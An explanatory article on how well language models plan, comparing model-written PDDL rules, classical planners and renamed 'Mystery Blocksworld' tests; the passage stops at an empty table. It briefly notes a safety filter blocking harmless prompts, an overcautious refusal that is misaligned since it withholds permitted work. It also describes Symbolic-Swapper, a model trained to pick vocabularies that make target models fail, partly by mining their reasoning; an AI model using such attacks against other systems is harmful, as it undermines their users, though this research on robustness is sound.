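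By the end of 2026, a method developed from the 2022 study could complete about three-quarters of household tasks, with a program checking the result. Lenient judges therefore can't explain all of the models' success on these tasks. This result doesn't address the objection that such tasks need little ordering of steps.

### Writing the rules and leaving the order to a planner

If a language model contains more knowledge about actions than about how to order them, it could write the rules for each action, and another program could find the plan. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. They gave it short descriptions of 22 actions for a one-armed household robot, with two actions from Blocksworld as examples. GPT-4 had to write each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL, defining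 whatever predicates it needed.

The model went through the list of actions twice. On the first pass, it could easily leave out the fact that a piece of furniture might be closed. When it wrote the action for opening furniture, it added this kind of fact to its list of facts and could then use it in other actions on the second pass. As in the milk example, though on a smaller scale, the model may have the knowledge but need something to prompt its use.

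Experts in PDDL then corrected the results. They found 53 errors in a household domain whose corrected version had 271 parameters and conditions. The prompts for those results had mentioned some of the robot's limitations. The researchers also tried minimal descriptions, such as "this action enables the robot to use a microwave to heat food", which left GPT-4 to rely on world knowledge. The experts found about 45 errors in that version, but they used a looser standard, checking only whether the actions connected properly with each other.

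One precondition GPT-4 left out was that an object must have nothing stacked on it before it can be picked up from a piece of furniture. GPT-4 omitted this even when its list already included a fact about stacking, and even though the examples in the prompt came from Blocksworld, where this is the central rule.

After the corrections, the classical planner Fast Downward found valid plans for 95% of the household tasks. The remaining failures came from errors in translating the user's request into a formal goal. GPT-4 found valid plans for 15% of the tasks by itself, and for 48% with up to eight rounds of error feedback per task from VAL. The result strongly supports dividing the work between the model and a planner. But the 95% doesn't measure the model's world knowledge, because human experts had first fixed every error in the rules.

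The classical planner sometimes did odd things that the rules allowed, such as leaving a knife on top of a toaster. GPT-4's plans rarely included such steps. People have many expectations about kitchens that they wouldn't think to write in a domain description, and GPT-4 had apparently learned some of them.

In *Large Language Models as Planning Domain Generators*, Oswald, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of model-written rules without human experts. They took nine existing domains, removed one action at a time, and asked a model to rewrite it from a one-line description and a list of the facts it could use. A program then tested whether plans made with the original rules worked under the new ones, and vice versa. The best of seven models, LLaMA 2 70B, wrote valid PDDL 94% of the time but matched the original domain in only about 25% of cases. In another 44%, the PDDL was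 valid but the planner couldn't find any plan with it. Adding some of the preconditions to the description made little difference to the LLaMA models but improved StarCoder, a coding model, by around 10 points.

The test is strict, since even a reasonable rule fails if it differs from the one in the original domain. World knowledge includes the fact that a fridge must be open before anyone takes out the milk, but not that a particular robot closes fridges only with an empty hand.

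*TESS* describes a system that also divides the work, in this case between a language model and a search program, and reports no correction by experts. The language model writes two Python functions for each type of action, one that tests whether the action is possible and one that changes the state. Its prompt includes one handwritten function as an example. The language model also translates the instruction into goal conditions, and the search program looks for a sequence of actions that satisfies them.

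| Test set | Updated version of Huang's method | TESS |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| New objects | 46.0% | 71.4% |
| New tasks | 73.4% | 74.7% |

TESS did better even though it had to explore the house to find things, while the other method received the full description at the start. The large gain with new objects suggests that explicit rules help when a remembered procedure fits less well. The gain almost disappears on new tasks, which is harder to explain. Those tasks may need little ordering, as Valmeekam and colleagues would expect, or the language model may have got more of the goals wrong.

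Goals can depend on world knowledge as much as rules do. A planner that has to get milk onto a table will leave the fridge open unless the goal includes closing it, which most people would assume. In *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025), the researchers told their system, TAPAS, to remember that the goal of any problem involving a fridge should include the fridge being closed. TAPAS added this condition on a later task that didn't mention closing the fridge.

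Researchers still don't rely on a model's first draft of the rules. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (November 2026) describes a system that checks each action after writing it, then makes further repairs at the level of whole plans.

### What stating the rules adds

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave the same model the same problem with and without rules, which none of the studies above did, but they tested prediction rather than planning. They used 31 text games about elementary science and everyday activities such as washing dishes. GPT-4 received the current state of a game and one action, and had to predict the next state. Some changes come directly from the action, as when someone turns on a tap, and others follow from how the world works, as when the cup under the tap fills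 with water.

Every prompt included one or two worked examples from another game. GPT-4 also received rules written by a human expert, rules written by GPT-4, or no rules. GPT-4 wrote its rules after reading the game's program code, so that condition doesn't test world knowledge alone. The table gives the share of correct predictions in cases where something changed and GPT-4 had to write out the whole new state. The last row is a separate test, in which GPT-4 predicted the score and whether the game was over.

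| What GPT-4 predicted | No rules | Human-written rules | Model-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes caused directly by the action | 70.8% | 77.1% | 76.1% |
| Changes that followed without an action | 24.4% | 38.6% | 44.1% |
| Score and end of the game | 61.5% | 81.8% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 predicted most of the direct effects without being told any rules, and the rules added only about 6 points. Its world knowledge already covered most of these effects, such as what happens when someone turns on a tap. The rules helped much more with predicting the game's score, because knowing about dishes doesn't tell you how many points a game awards for washing them.

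The gains from rules also depended on the format of the answer. When GPT-4 had to list only what had changed, human-written rules improved its predictions of direct effects from 67.7% to 68.4%, but didn't improve its predictions of changes that followed without an action. Having the rules in the prompt evidently didn't guarantee that GPT-4 would use them.

State changes remained difficult to predict after further training. *RLVR-World* (2025) trained a language model on the same kind of prediction, and the model was right 74% of the time when the state stayed the same but only 33% of the time when it changed.

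Errors of this size would often ruin a plan made by simulating each step, but a model that recalls the plan doesn't have to simulate it. If a model did simulate the four-step milk plan, predicting the direct effects of each action with 77% accuracy and making independent errors, it would get all four steps right about 35% of the time.

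## Plans from stated rules, with familiar and with meaningless names

When a prompt states the rules, a program can check the plan, but the model can still draw on world knowledge. If the description contains the word "fridge", the model can use what it has learned about fridges, including how people usually get milk out of them. Researchers remove this help by replacing the names of the actions, facts and objects throughout the problem while leaving its structure unchanged. The rules stay the same, but the model can no longer tell from the names what they are about. Many papers call this renaming obfuscation.

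### Renaming one action

Blocksworld has four actions and five kinds of fact. In PDDL, the `pick-up` action lifts a block off the table. Its preconditions are that the block is `clear` and `ontable` and that the hand is empty (`handempty`). Its effects make `holding` true and those three facts false.

To rename it, a researcher lists every name in the domain, assigns each one a new name, and substitutes the new names wherever the old ones occur. The best-known renamed domain is Mystery Blocksworld, from the *PlanBench* collection by Valmeekam and colleagues. It comes in two versions, one with misleading English words and one with random strings. These are the names that matter for picking up a block:

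| Meaning | Familiar name | Misleading word | Random string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block from the table | pick-up | attack | 1jpkithdyjmlikck |
| Nothing is on the block | clear | province | aqcjuuehivl8auwt |
| The block is on the table | ontable | planet | 51nbwlachmfartjn |
| The hand is empty | handempty | harmony | 3covmuy4yrjthijd |
| The hand is holding the block | holding | pain | gk5asm3f7u1fekpj |

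In the version with the misleading words, you can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and "harmony" holds. The attack makes "pain" true of the object and the other three facts false.

Putting down a block becomes "succumb", stacking becomes "overcome", unstacking becomes "feast", and a block that is on another "craves" it. The six-step solution to the three-block problem is now "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A, overcome A from B". Someone without the key could still find this plan, but only by carefully tracking conditions with names like "province", "planet" and "pain".

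A classical planner does nothing else even when the names are familiar. It never uses a name except to check whether it is the same as another name, and renaming doesn't affect those checks as long as no two old names get the same new one. If *r* is the renaming, then taking a renamed action in a renamed state gives

(*r*(*s*) ∪ *r*(add(*a*))) \ *r*(del(*a*)) = *r*(*s*′),

which is just the renamed version of the state that the original action would have produced. A plan is therefore valid in the original problem exactly when its renamed version is valid in the renamed problem. Drew McDermott brought renamed domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners really were independent of any particular domain.

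When the prompt is in plain English, the familiar and renamed versions of Blocksworld differ in more than their names. The familiar description defines a block as clear if nothing is on top of it, and leaves the reader to infer that unstacking a block clears the one below. The renamed description lists every precondition and effect in full. The PDDL prompts differ only in their names, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the names.

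### GPT-4 in 2023

Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 and four earlier OpenAI models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Each prompt contained the domain description, usually one solved example, and the new problem. The model had one attempt. A program translated any English plan back into PDDL, and VAL checked it. These are the shares of the 600 problems that GPT-4 solved:

| Prompt | Familiar names | Misleading words | Random strings |
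|---|---|---|---|
| English, one example | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| English, no example | 35.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| English, example with every state written out | 35.7% | 9.0% | not reported |
| PDDL, one example | 12.5% | 2.8% | not reported |
| PDDL, no example | 17.7% | 0.5% | not reported |

With one example in English, GPT-4 produced 206 correct plans with familiar names, 26 with misleading words, and 12 with random strings. The drop in the PDDL rows is also large, so the extra differences between the English prompts can't explain all of the drop in English. GPT-3.5 solved none of the renamed problems in English and usually answered that they had no solution.

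The table also shows a difference between prompt formats. With familiar names and one example, GPT-4 solved almost three times as many problems in English as in PDDL, although both prompts described the same rules. But in Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, it solved 28 of 200 problems in each format.

The study's appendix includes GPT-4's answers to one problem in five different prompts, each with one example. A is on B, D is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The shortest solution is to move D to the table and put C on A. The table gives GPT-4's plans translated back into ordinary block terms:

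| Prompt | GPT-4's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English, familiar | unstack D from C, put down D, unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C on A | valid |
| English, misleading | unstack A from B, put down A, pick up D, stack D on A, unstack C from A | fails at step 3 |
| English, random | unstack A from B, put down A, pick up D, stack D on C | fails at step 3 |
| PDDL, familiar | unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C on A | fails at step 3 |
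| PDDL, misleading | unstack A from B, put down A, pick up C, stack C on A | fails at step 3 |

In the example in these prompts, B was on C and the goal was to have C on B. The solution was to unstack B, put it down, pick up C and stack C on B. In both PDDL prompts, GPT-4 wrote the same four actions in the same order, with A as the block to move first. That plan can't work because D is still on top of C. This looks very much like approximate retrieval, in which GPT-4 copied the sequence of actions from the example and filled in the letters from the new problem. It also happened with familiar names, so they didn't guarantee that GPT-4 would use the rules.

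*PlanBench* includes problems that a model can solve by copying the plan from the worked example. The example has the same initial state and goal as the new problem, with the facts in the goal in a different order. InstructGPT-3, an older model, solved 77.8% of these problems and GPT-4 solved 76.8%. On ordinary Blocksworld problems, where the example's plan was not the answer, InstructGPT-3 solved only 6.8%.

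To find out how hard the 600 problems were for people, the researchers asked 50 participants to solve one each after reading the same description and an example. Thirty-nine wrote a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. The other 11 plans all included an action that couldn't be executed. People did much better than GPT-4 (78% to 34%), but they saw only the version with familiar names, so the comparison doesn't show how much renaming would have hurt them.

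GPT-3 solved 6 of the 600 problems with one example in the prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a separate set of 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions, it solved 122. They described the effect as limited, and GPT-4 did better without any such training. Still, the rise from 1% to 20% is large, though Kambhampati would point out that it may only mean GPT-3 had more Blocksworld plans to retrieve.

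Names also affected how well GPT-4 corrected its failed plans. For each version, the researchers took 50 problems it had got wrong and gave it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of the problems with familiar names, but only 5 of those with misleading names.

Even GPT-4's invalid plans could be useful when the names were familiar. The researchers passed its plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a draft and repairs it:

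| Starting point for LPG | Search steps, familiar names | Search steps, misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's plan | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Empty plan | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Random plan | 20.1 | 20.5 |

Starting from a GPT-4 draft cut the LPG planner's search almost in half when the names were familiar, but LPG did slightly better without a draft when the names were misleading. Evidently, many of GPT-4's incorrect Blocksworld plans were roughly right with familiar names, but much less so once the names changed.

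Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns. A system that used only the stated rules could not have produced these results, but it is less clear whether the size of the drop in performance with meaningless names measures how much GPT-4 relied on retrieval.

### o1 in 2024

For more than a year, better language models improved on the familiar problems but not on the renamed ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues returned to *PlanBench* in October 2024, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B was the best ordinary language model on the familiar problems. It solved 62.6% of them, nearly twice GPT-4's share, but at most 3.5% of those with misleading words. GPT-4's 4.3% was still the highest score by an ordinary model on the misleading version. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had no score on that version because its safety filter blocked the prompts as possibly dangerous,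 presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain".

OpenAI's o1 did much better. The researchers tested an early version, o1-preview, and the smaller o1-mini, without giving either an example:

| Version | o1-preview | o1-mini | Average time for o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 97.8% | 56.6% | 40 seconds |
| Misleading words | 52.8% | 19.1% | 83 seconds |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 3.5% | 111 seconds |

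The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in all three versions, in an average of 0.12 seconds.

By 2024 the misleading words had been public long enough to be in training data, so a model might have learned that "attack" in such a prompt means picking up a block. The researchers therefore generated new random strings for o1. It solved more than 200 of the problems that used them, and it can't have done so by remembering the names, because they had never been used before. The researchers also rewrote the prompt for this version, so the names alone may not explain the 15-point difference between misleading words and random strings.

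The results were similar in Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94% of the problems with familiar names and 52% with new random ones. In both domains, changing the names lowered its score substantially but did not affect Fast Downward.

In the same study, the researchers told GPT-4 what the terms in Mystery Blocksworld meant. They explained in the prompt that "province" meant a clear block, "harmony" meant an empty hand, and so on for every fact and action. They also suggested that GPT-4 plan in terms of blocks and translate the plan back at the end. GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems, far below its score when the prompt described blocks from the start. It could probably have translated any single word, so the difficulty seems to lie in translating and planning together.

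Even with familiar names, o1-preview was unreliable on larger problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. When a validator program pointed out errors in its plans over several rounds, it solved 98.2%.

The researchers also made 100 problems impossible by adding a fact to the goal, for example by asking for C on D as well as D on C. With familiar names, o1-preview correctly labelled 27 of them impossible. It gave an empty plan for 19 and a full plan, which was necessarily invalid, for the other 54. With random strings it labelled only 16 correctly, and it also labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had hardly ever labelled any problem impossible, so 27 was some improvement. But an exhaustive search would have identified all 100, and there are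 few states to search with five blocks or fewer.

### Eight domains with random names

The problems in *PlanBench* are small, and most come from a domain that appears in many textbooks. Corrêa and colleagues generated a much harder set of 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps.

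Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, with solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked the plans. In the renamed version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

For comparison, the researchers ran three leading classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 competition.

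| Solver | Familiar names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the classical planners when the names were familiar, and came within three tasks of the best planner when random strings replaced them. GPT-4.1, an ordinary language model that OpenAI released only months before GPT-5, solved none of the renamed tasks. Some valid plans were very long, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729 steps.

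Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks could be partly chance, since it attempted each task only once. If all attempts were independent, that loss would be about 1.1 standard errors, while GPT-5's difference of 53 tasks would be about 4. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because the familiar and renamed sets contain the same tasks. Some scores rose after renaming. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with familiar names and 39 with random ones.

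Childsnack is the closest of the eight domains to an everyday task. It involves making sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies, and serving them at the right tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks with familiar names. It solved 40 when random strings replaced those names and nothing in the prompt mentioned bread, children or allergies. The best classical planner solved 31. World knowledge about sandwiches can't have contributed much to Gemini's 40 plans unless the model had worked out that the task was about sandwiches.

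### Recognising a domain without its names

A model might work out what a renamed problem is about, because renaming leaves the structure intact. For example, the rules of Sokoban, a well-known puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, are recognisable whatever the names are. A model that recognised the puzzle could still use what it had learned about it.

Corrêa and colleagues checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the planning domains in the reasoning text it wrote before its answers. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile (robots painting a pattern on floor tiles) and Transport (vehicles delivering packages). It never identified Childsnack, Miconic (an elevator carrying passengers), Rovers (vehicles exploring a planet) or Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts at a gate).

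| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, familiar | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| **Recognised domains** | **104** | **97** | **105** |
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| **Unrecognised domains** | **141** | **134** | **129** |

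With meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a net 7 fewer tasks in the domains it recognised and a net 7 fewer in those it didn't. In the unrecognised domains it still solved 134 tasks, 95% of the number it solved there with familiar names and slightly more than Scorpion Maidu. This is strong evidence that the model can plan from rules whose subject it hasn't identified, since it should have done much worse in these domains if its high score had depended on recognising them.

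Recognition may still have made a difference, despite the matching losses. Without the familiar names, GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the four recognised domains and 17% in the other four, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. If removing the names generally does more harm in these four domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro may have avoided a similar loss because it recognised them. The totals also combine different results, such as a loss of 7 tasks in Floortile and a gain of 4 in Transport. And a model could use a resemblance to a familiar problem without mentioning it in its reasoning text.

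A model that recognises a domain can recall a general method as well as a specific plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This well-known strategy takes extra steps, but it always works and avoids the conflicts between subgoals that make the three-block problem awkward. The model could have recalled the strategy from its training, but the tasks were new, so it still had to apply the strategy to each arrangement of blocks and track their positions, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

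Gemini 3.1 Pro also used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit, so it might have solved some of its 14 lost tasks with more tokens. Similarly, o1's response times more than doubled when random strings replaced familiar names.

### Later results

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports something similar for simple games. The researchers disguised tic-tac-toe as a game about a magic square, a grid of numbers in which every line has the same sum. Choosing three numbers with that sum is the same as completing a line. In another version, they turned the magic square into a story. Most models played about as well as before, although a few got worse in some versions. The models wrote more tokens per move as the disguise became more complicated, and in their reasoning they often identified the hidden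 game from its rules. These games are much smaller than a planning task, and a model that has identified tic-tac-toe can recall plenty of advice about how to play it.

Weaker models still have trouble with renamed Blocksworld. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a robot planning system that uses a language model to propose and repair plans, reproduces scores from an earlier study in which models planning directly solved none of the renamed problems. Qwen3-32B, an open model, found misleading words harder than random strings and reasoned for longer about them. GPT-4 and o1-preview had done better with the misleading words, one slightly and the other considerably, so neither kind of renaming is always harder. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed Blocksworld a little at a time, and the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming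 to 40.0% with every predicate renamed.

All these studies used names picked by hand or generated at random. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a language model, Symbolic-Swapper, to find the names that most disrupt planning. Symbolic-Swapper proposes several vocabularies for the same domain, and a target model tries to plan with each one. Training makes Symbolic-Swapper more likely to produce vocabularies that led to failure, and also rewards it for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. Another model reads the target's reasoning text and suggests how to exploit the target's difficulties.

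Symbolic-Swapper can change only the names in a prompt, and each new name must be a single string without spaces, so a classical planner could still solve every task. The new names cut the attacked models' success by more than 70%, even on fairly easy tasks, and worked against models of different designs. The models reasoned worse and corrected themselves less well, but they still showed some understanding of the domain.

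This is a much harsher test than random renaming. Random strings give an idea of how a model copes with unfamiliar names in general, and on that test Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solved tasks. Obadinma and Zhu looked for the worst case, using names optimised to cause failure. Few real domain descriptions would contain such names, so their 70% doesn't predict how often a model will fail in practice. But if a model's plans depended only on the stated rules, changing the names could not have had this effect.

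## What the loss after renaming measures

If a model's score drops when only the names change, the model must have been using the names, but it was not necessarily retrieving its plans. A model that reasons over the rules could also score much lower with strange names if it sometimes misreads strings and loses track of which facts are true. A classical planner loses nothing from renaming because it reasons over the rules without making these errors.

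### What a familiar name supplies

When random strings replace every name in the milk problem, the model can no longer use its world knowledge about fridges. People who treat the drop in performance as a sign of retrieval are thinking of this lost knowledge.

Renaming also makes facts harder for the model to keep track of. The name "fridge open" shows what the fact means and implies that "fridge closed" can't be true at the same time. With a random string, the model has to go back to the rules each time to work this out. Errors then compound over the steps of a plan. Suppose a model derives every plan from the rules and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce a valid ten-step plan about 90% of the time. If strange names lower its accuracy to 93% per step, its success rate falls to about 48%. Renaming can therefore nearly halve a model's success rate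 even if the model never retrieved a plan.

Random strings are also unlike the ordinary words and code that language models mostly learn from, and models process a long random string as many short fragments. They can therefore make mistakes even when copying a name.

Finally, names help a model choose which action to try first. "Put the milk on the table" sounds like the last step, and "open the fridge" like an early one. A model that reasons can use these hints to decide where to search while still checking every step against the rules. Without them, it may run out of reasoning tokens before it finds a plan.

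Classical planners need guidance too, but they compute it from the rules. One standard estimate adds up how many rounds of actions each missing goal fact would take if actions never made anything false. Debnath and colleagues found that, in a renamed version of Blocksworld, this estimate ranked problems almost in order of their shortest plan length, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). The description therefore still contains the information after renaming, but a model that got it from the names has to find another way to extract it.

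A system that derived every plan from the stated rules could suffer from all of these except the loss of world knowledge. To see what this does to the usual inference, suppose a model retrieved a share *r* of the plans it got right with familiar names and derived the rest. After renaming, it still solves a fraction *a* of the problems whose plans it had retrieved and a fraction *b* of those whose plans it had derived. Leaving aside any problems it solves only after renaming, the share of its successes that it loses is

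*L* = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*).

The loss *L* equals the share of retrieval *r* in general only if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, that is, only if renaming makes retrieval fail completely and does not lower a reasoner's performance.

### Renaming a quarter of the names at a time

Debnath and colleagues wanted to separate the difficulty of a problem's structure from that of its vocabulary. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open language model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens. The model received the full rules in PDDL with no solved example, and a program executed its plans. The problems were small; the median shortest plan in the pool they came from had four steps.

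| Names replaced | Valid plans | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 27 of 40 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 25 of 40 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 19 of 40 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 15 of 40 |
| All | 40.0% | 16 of 40 |

The model attempted a plan every time, even though the prompt allowed it to answer that none existed. The whole decline came from an increase in malformed and inapplicable actions. A malformed action can't be read by the program or has a name that isn't in the renamed domain, which suggests the model had trouble copying unusual text. An inapplicable action has a precondition that isn't met. The model could have lost track of the state or recalled a plan that doesn't fit the problem.

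Debnath and colleagues attribute the drop entirely to how easily the model could interpret the symbols. That seems right, since the structure never changed, but "interpreting the symbols" covers everything from recalling a stored plan to copying a string. The model lost 11 of its 27 successes, or 41%. In the equation above, this loss is equally consistent with a model that retrieved everything (*r* = 1, *a* = 0.59) and one that retrieved nothing (*r* = 0, *b* = 0.59).

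The size of the drop is also uncertain. With 40 problems, the 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows run from 52% to 80% and from 26% to 55%. In a separate comparison in the same study, which used different problems for each version, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% with familiar names and 35% with names such as "pred7" and "act3". The samples may have differed in difficulty, so this doesn't overturn the main result. But the model's score with familiar names differed more between the two samples (67.5% and 30%) than its score in the main result differed between no renaming and full renaming. In the separate comparison, two smaller models each solved 40% of the problems with familiar names, but one solved 27.5% of the renamed problems and the other solved none.

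### Giving the model a key

GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems even when the prompt included a key to the strange names, which should have helped if the names were the problem. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had expected the key to close much of the gap between Mystery and ordinary Blocksworld if GPT-4 could combine two skills. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, and GPT-4 did much better on ordinary Blocksworld.

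In fact it closed only between a fifth and just over a quarter of the gap, depending on whether the comparison is with GPT-4's earlier scores with or without a solved example. The possible causes of the loss lead to different expectations:

| What the model lacks without familiar names | Expected effect of a key |
|---|---|
| Access to stored plans | Large if the model can look up a plan by meaning, small if the prompt itself has to look like Blocksworld |
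| Names that are easy to keep track of | Small, since the strange names remain and each one now needs a lookup |
| Ordinary text | Small, since the strange text remains |
| Guidance about what to try first | Large, since the key identifies each action |

The small gain is evidence against lost guidance being the main cause, at least for GPT-4, and against the idea that GPT-4 had a stock of Blocksworld plans it could use whenever it recognized a problem as being about blocks. The remaining explanations are that retrieval depends on the wording of the prompt, or that GPT-4 has trouble with bookkeeping or with unusual text. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but GPT-4's trouble combining translation and planning is a weakness in reasoning wherever its plans come from.

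Obadinma and Zhu tested whether a model could work out the new names separately from whether it could plan, using a stronger model and no key. They took tasks from Go To Object, in which an agent has to reach a particular object on a grid, and renamed the terms using vocabularies written by their attack model, Symbolic-Swapper. They then asked DeepSeek-R1 only to work out what each name stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, even from vocabularies that had reliably made its plans fail. When the researchers rewrote the tasks in the recovered words, R1's success rate was high again. The results for Blocksworld were similar, although R1 recovered somewhat fewer names.

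R1 could therefore have worked out what the names meant, but it didn't use that ability well while planning. Translating first restores familiar words, easier bookkeeping, guidance and any stored plans together, so the recovery doesn't show which of them R1 had been missing.

Obadinma and Zhu's analysis suggests that R1's difficulties didn't come mainly from very long prompts or from text to which a language model assigns very low probability. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) asked models to work out successive states of games from their formal rules, with three kinds of renaming. The loss was mild overall. Dictionary words caused the most trouble and random strings the least, although random strings are more unusual text. Unlike a random string, a word like "attack" has associations that conflict with the rule it now stands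 for. But o1-preview did worse with random strings than with misleading words in Blocksworld, so unusual text may still matter for some models or tasks.

Renaming also changed the length of R1's answers. In Blocksworld, R1 wrote about 14,000 tokens per problem with the original names and 31,000 with Symbolic-Swapper's, perhaps because it had more to keep track of or more dead ends to explore. In Go To Object, its answers shrank from 13,900 tokens to 10,600, and words such as "wait", which often mark a correction, fell from 61 per answer to 19. The new names seem to have made R1 check its work less in that task.

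### Writing the rules for a planner

A model can also read a renamed problem without having to solve it. Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, gave models descriptions of planning problems in English. In one condition, the model wrote the plan. In the other, it wrote the actions, initial state and goal in PDDL, and a classical planner found the plan. VAL checked the plans from both conditions against the original rules. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4o solved:

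| GPT-4o's job | Familiar names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | 33 | 0 |
| Write the PDDL for a planner | 60 | 70 |

The familiar and renamed descriptions listed every precondition and effect in the same fixed format, which avoids one confound in *PlanBench*. But the familiar problems had up to 15 blocks, while the renamed ones came from *PlanBench* and had no more than five. The increase from 60 to 70 may therefore have happened only because the renamed problems were easier to write down. The fall from 33 to 0 is more striking because the smaller problems should have helped GPT-4o there too.

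GPT-4o could read the strange names and copy them accurately enough to produce working rules for most of the renamed problems. This rules out the simplest version of the unusual-text explanation, in which the model can't process such prompts. It struggled when it also had to decide what to do and keep track of the results. A model that relies on recall would lack its stored plans for these steps, but a model that reasons would also have to do its searching and tracking here.

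Huang and Zhang point out that translating rules in a fixed format is close to copying. Each English sentence names a fact that has to be true, and the model puts the same name into a PDDL list. More natural descriptions were harder to translate, even with familiar names. For example, a natural description might say that a block is on top of a stack without saying that it is "clear", and models often left that fact out of the PDDL.

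*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Renaming again greatly reduced the success of direct planning but had little effect on PDDL writing. The researchers then added a one-sentence constraint to each problem, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. On the renamed problems, this cut the success of every model that wrote PDDL by two-thirds or more. With familiar names, such constraints often halved performance.

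The model can't just copy a requirement like this into a list of preconditions. It may have to define a new fact that records which block moved last, then change several actions to use it. The planner still did all the planning, so missing stored plans can't explain the larger drop on renamed problems. The models might have relied on a remembered PDDL file for Blocksworld, since the domain is so widely used, but familiar words would also help a model that was working out the new rules.

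### One model, several losses

If the loss after renaming measured how much a model retrieves, it should be about the same for any set of meaningless names. Obadinma and Zhu tested three kinds of renaming on the same types of task: random English words, deceptive names from an untrained attack model, and names from the trained Symbolic-Swapper. In Unlock, an agent on a grid picks up a key and opens a door. These are the success rates when the models had one attempt and no feedback:

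| Task and model | Original names | Random words | Untrained attacker | Symbolic-Swapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 63% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 70% | 16% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 55% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 72% | 40% |

In Unlock, R1 lost 12% of its successes with random words and 83% with Symbolic-Swapper's names. These losses can't both equal the share of its original plans that R1 retrieved. Random words hurt o4-mini more than R1, but in Blocksworld the untrained attacker's names hurt R1 more. A ranking of models by how much they retrieve would therefore depend on which words the tester chose.

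The prompt can matter just as much. Goh, Kos and Goel (2026), in *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks*, replaced the domain description in *PlanBench* with a structured file in JSON, a format that looks like program code. The file describes the goals an action can serve, the method for achieving each goal, and the concepts and relations involved. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of problems solved with an ordinary prompt and the second is the percentage with the structured one:

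| Model | Familiar names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
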